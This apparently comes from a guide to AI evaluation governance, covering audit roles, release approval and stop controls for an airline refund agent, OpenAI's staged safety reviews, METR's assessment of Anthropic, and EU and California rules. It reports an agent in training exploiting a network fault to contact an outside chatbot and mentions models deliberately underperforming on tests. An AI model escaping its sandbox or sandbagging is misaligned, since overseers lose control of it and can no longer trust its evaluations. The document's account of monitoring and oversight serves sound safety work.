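When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend sharing them with an independent party and including that party's statement in the report. The statement should specify what the auditor examined. For example, "We recalculated the 70% from the original verdicts and read 50 transcripts of our own choosing" gives readers who will never see the private tasks a reason to believe the score. "We reviewed the evaluation" is too vague because it could mean the auditor spent an hour looking at slides, and access alone proves little, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues in its title.

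## Who approves, who checks and who can overrule

An auditor who recalculates the refund agent's score can confirm that 70% is below the 75% pass mark, but can't stop the airline from releasing the agent. Someone at the airline needs the power to block the release, and the airline should decide in advance who can overrule that person. Otherwise, the most senior person who wants a launch will probably decide after seeing the score.

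### Six roles at the airline

| Role | What the person decides | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the standard | What the policy means and where the pass mark lies | Product owner |
| Test builder | Which tasks, answer keys and graders apply the standard | Evaluation engineer |
| Grader | Whether a run meets the standard | Two refunds clerks |
| Adjudicator | Which verdict stands when graders disagree | Third clerk |
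| Release approver | Whether the agent may go live, and with what limits | Head of payment risk |
| Auditor | Whether everyone followed the rules | Outside firm |

One person can hold some of these roles together. A clerk who grades runs can also write test tasks, for example. Other combinations leave people checking their own work:

- If the agent's developers build the test, they may leave out the same situations they forgot when they built the agent.
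- If a grader adjudicates a dispute about their own verdict, the other grader has little chance.
- If the product owner also approves releases, they can make any agent pass by lowering the pass mark.
- If the auditor holds any other role, part of the audit covers the auditor's own decisions.

An approver with a launch bonus has the same conflict, even with no other role.

A second check helps only if the second person looks at the evidence. Suppose the approver and the auditor would each miss 20% of unfit releases when working alone. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If the auditor reads only the approver's summary, the same omissions will mislead both of them, and the figure could stay close to 20%.

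A company of three people can't give each of the six roles to a different person. One person could own the standard, build the test and settle disputes, another could grade the runs, and the third could approve releases. The company should still pay an outsider to do the audit.

### One disputed release

The refund agent's corrected success rate was 70%, with an interval of 65% to 75%, so under the airline's rule the agent can't pay refunds without a clerk's approval. The project manager, whose team built the agent, wants to launch before the holidays.

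She starts by appealing the 27 runs that the clerks failed for lack of consent, because she thinks the clerks were too strict. An appeal can challenge how the clerks applied the standard, but it can't change the standard. She can argue that a customer did say yes after seeing the details, but not that an opening request should count as consent. The third clerk settled some of these verdicts, so a supervisor from another desk hears the appeal. He rereads the 27 fails mixed with 27 randomly chosen passes, without knowing which are which.

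The supervisor decides that four of the fails should have passed. That raises the clerks' count of good runs from 140 to 144 out of 200, and the corrected estimate from 70% to 72%. But he also finds one bad run among the 27 passes. At that rate, the 140 original passes would contain about five bad runs, enough to cancel the gain. One run is weak evidence, so he spends about 38 hours rereading the other 113 passes and finds three more bad runs. Four verdicts have now changed in each direction, so the estimate is back at 70%. If the appeal had covered only the fails, the estimate would have been two points too high.

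The manager then asks for an exception that would allow a limited release without changing the pass mark. She proposes that the agent pay refunds below $100 by itself. The 200 runs include 60 such refunds, and the clerks passed 51 of them (85%).

She picked this group after seeing the results, and someone who searches ten groups for one above 75% may well find one by luck. A limit on the refund also doesn't limit the harm, because a customer who loses a $60 seat without agreeing to it may have to pay far more for another one.

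The approver refuses the launch but sets out what would change the decision:

- The agent must reach 75% on 200 new runs with refunds below $100. If its true rate is 85%, the interval will be about 79% to 89%, which is narrow enough to settle the question.
- A clerk must confirm consent before each cancellation.
- The exception ends after 60 days unless the approver renews it.
- It ends immediately if the failure rate in live conversations exceeds a limit set before launch.

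The manager can still take her case to the chief operating officer. If nobody could overrule the approver, the airline would have no way to correct the approver's mistakes. But if an executive could do it with a phone call, the approver would have no real power. The airline could let the chief operating officer overrule the refusal in writing, after reading the auditor's opinion, and require copies of both to go to the board within a week. An executive who has to sign for the risk will probably look at it more carefully.

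In this case, the chief operating officer leaves the refusal in place. The auditor, who has no vote on the release, checks that the approver set the terms before anyone saw the new runs and that the supervisor didn't know which verdicts he was reviewing.

Once an agent is live, the airline also needs a way to stop it quickly. At 10,000 conversations a month, the agent deals with about 28 customers every two hours. If a clerk stops it by mistake for two hours, those customers have to wait for a person. If a clerk sees a real fault but needs two hours to reach a manager, they deal with a faulty agent that can cancel their bookings, which is usually much worse. Any clerk on duty should therefore be able to stop the agent, but only the approver should be able to restart it.

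### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to public release. Before each move to a new stage, a model has to pass a safety review that examines both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
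|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own behaviour, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Release | Wherever customers use it | The same behaviour and classifiers, plus investigation of misuse afterwards |

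The first review matters because a model can damage the company's own systems before any customer uses it. Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests whether it gets around security restrictions, and replays records of internal coding work to see how it tends to behave. Release requires more tests, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models.

OpenAI also wants developers to write *safety cases*, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. The November rules allow for stopping training or withholding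 a release when the evidence is insufficient.

A safety case for the refund agent would need more than its success rate. The airline might claim that the agent cancels without consent in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. It would support this by using code to search every run for violations and measuring how many the search misses, and it would state what could make the claim false. A reviewer could then challenge a specific step of the argument.

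OpenAI's rules also cover stop orders. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. The company's central stop system now cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A job also now stops automatically when monitoring detects internet access, which is probably more important, because the 35-second cutoff wouldn't help much if people took two hours to give the order. If the stop system fails, the models' output stops too. The airline could copy this by blocking refunds whenever its monitoring is down.

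It is less clear who at OpenAI can overrule whom. The internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the advisory group makes recommendations on releases, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

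It isn't clear how far that arrangement applies to the new reviews. In August 2026, OpenAI called its original 2023 framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Outsiders don't know whether the advisory group can keep a model from staff if the chief executive disagrees, or whether the board committee would hear of such a dispute before staff started using the model. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough, but how that promise works in practice depends on who decides whether a system is safe enough.

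### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can check a company's judgement if the company lets them see enough. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

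METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could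 and couldn't discuss.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

An Anthropic policy treats a large speed-up in AI progress as an early warning. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

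In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. The central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

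METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

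The measurements are inconclusive. METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

People therefore had to make several judgements:

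- **Which earlier period to compare with.** METR used an average over 19 months, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above the average, for example, 1.9 becomes 1.9 / 1.2, or about 1.6.
- **How much of the increase came from AI.** METR's subjective estimate was about 80%. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. Anthropic has to decide whether the threshold requires AI to explain the whole doubling or only most of it.
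- **How much to trust what staff report.** In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave this little weight, because people can work much faster while still waiting for computing power to run their experiments.
- **What the redacted evidence means.** METR and Anthropic researchers both found much of it open to several interpretations, and readers can't examine it.

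Anthropic's own tests were also becoming less useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that the company kept its rating for this risk at "low", but with less conviction, because models already scored near the top of its best task-based tests. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected details that could show competitors how to move faster.

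The risk may have been low, as both METR and Anthropic say, even if Anthropic had crossed the threshold. An early warning is useful because it comes before the danger is certain. If a company waits until the whole interval is above two, it loses much of the time the warning was supposed to provide. The policy should specify who decides whether a threshold has been crossed when the evidence falls on both sides of it, and what they should assume in the meantime.

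In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, mainly because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release showed that the model couldn't do this research. METR published its original review next to an updated one, so readers can see the objections it first raised. The airline's auditor should also give two separate opinions, one on whether the agent is ready and one on whether the airline's evidence shows that it is.

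### Internal, outside and government evaluators

Companies know their own systems best, but they also have the most to gain from a good result. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, warned that evaluations can be biased when companies write their own tests and grade themselves, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

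| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually the fullest, for as long as the work takes | Weak, because the company pays them and can dismiss them | Knows the system well, but may share its developers' assumptions |
| Outside evaluator under an agreement | Whatever the company grants, often for a few weeks | Depends on payment, future access and who controls publication | Has seen other companies' systems, but must learn this one |
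| Government institute | Voluntary agreements, or legal powers where they exist | Doesn't need the company's money, but has political pressures | May have secret information about threats, but competes with companies for staff |

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. METR's evaluations can differ on these conditions, so "METR evaluated the model" can mean very different things. The table compares three METR projects from 2026.

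| Project | What METR could examine | What the company could change |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but not METR's text |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 10 business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off |
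| AI research at Anthropic, August to October | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews, without using unreleased models | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the pilot, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is much better for readers than the October assessment, although METR saw far more of Anthropic's research process in October. The METR (2026) summary on Mythos 5.1 looks weakest on independence because the company could edit the text, but METR disclosed this at the top.

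An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. The companies could presumably withdraw both after a harsh report. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. This would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one company, but it wouldn't guarantee access.

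Government institutes have often relied on the same goodwill. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private evaluators, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. The company has since proposed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments strengthen public institutions so they can test models before release.

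External evaluators can also work inside a company temporarily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, introduces a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's protocols cover secure on-site workspace, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

A short contract between the airline and the auditor can settle most of these questions. The auditor gets the same fee whatever the verdict, chooses which transcripts to read, and may disclose that the airline withheld something. The airline may correct factual errors and remove customers' details, but it can't edit the conclusion.

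### What employees may tell an evaluator

An outside evaluator also depends on what employees feel free to tell it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover discussions with employees. Such rules need to be specific, because an employee who is allowed to speak to an evaluator may still share something the company forbids.

The airline should tell its clerks in writing which records they may show the auditor and whom to ask when they are unsure. It should also promise not to punish a clerk for answering the auditor's questions within those limits. Otherwise, a clerk who fears for their job may keep quiet about a disputed verdict.

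### What the law requires

Much of what OpenAI, Anthropic and METR do together is voluntary. As of December 2026, the main legal duties on evaluation in the EU and California apply to developers of the most powerful models.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Evaluation | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test the model with current methods, document attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks | No general duty to hire an outside evaluator, but the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
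| EU code of practice | Companies that choose to sign it | Detailed commitments on how to test and how to judge the results | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part, with no duty to use any |

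The EU Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A company can use the code or another method to show that it complies with the Act. According to Apollo Research (2026), the code requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, evaluators to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, and companies to leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

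The code requires companies to use independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A company may skip the evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searches early and can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty. The code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term precisely, so a company and an evaluator could still disagree about whether ten days is enough.

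SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the authority to deal with them. It doesn't give the same protection for reports to private evaluators such as METR.

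A voluntary practice can become a legal duty under SB 53, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its practices to the California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). It kept a separate Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can more easily drop a review it describes only in a blog post than one it has written into the framework the law requires.

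An airline that builds a refund agent on a supplier's model isn't a frontier developer, so these rules don't require it to hire an auditor or appoint a release approver. It can read the risk summaries that its supplier must publish, but those cover catastrophic risks and won't show whether the agent asks customers before it cancels their bookings.
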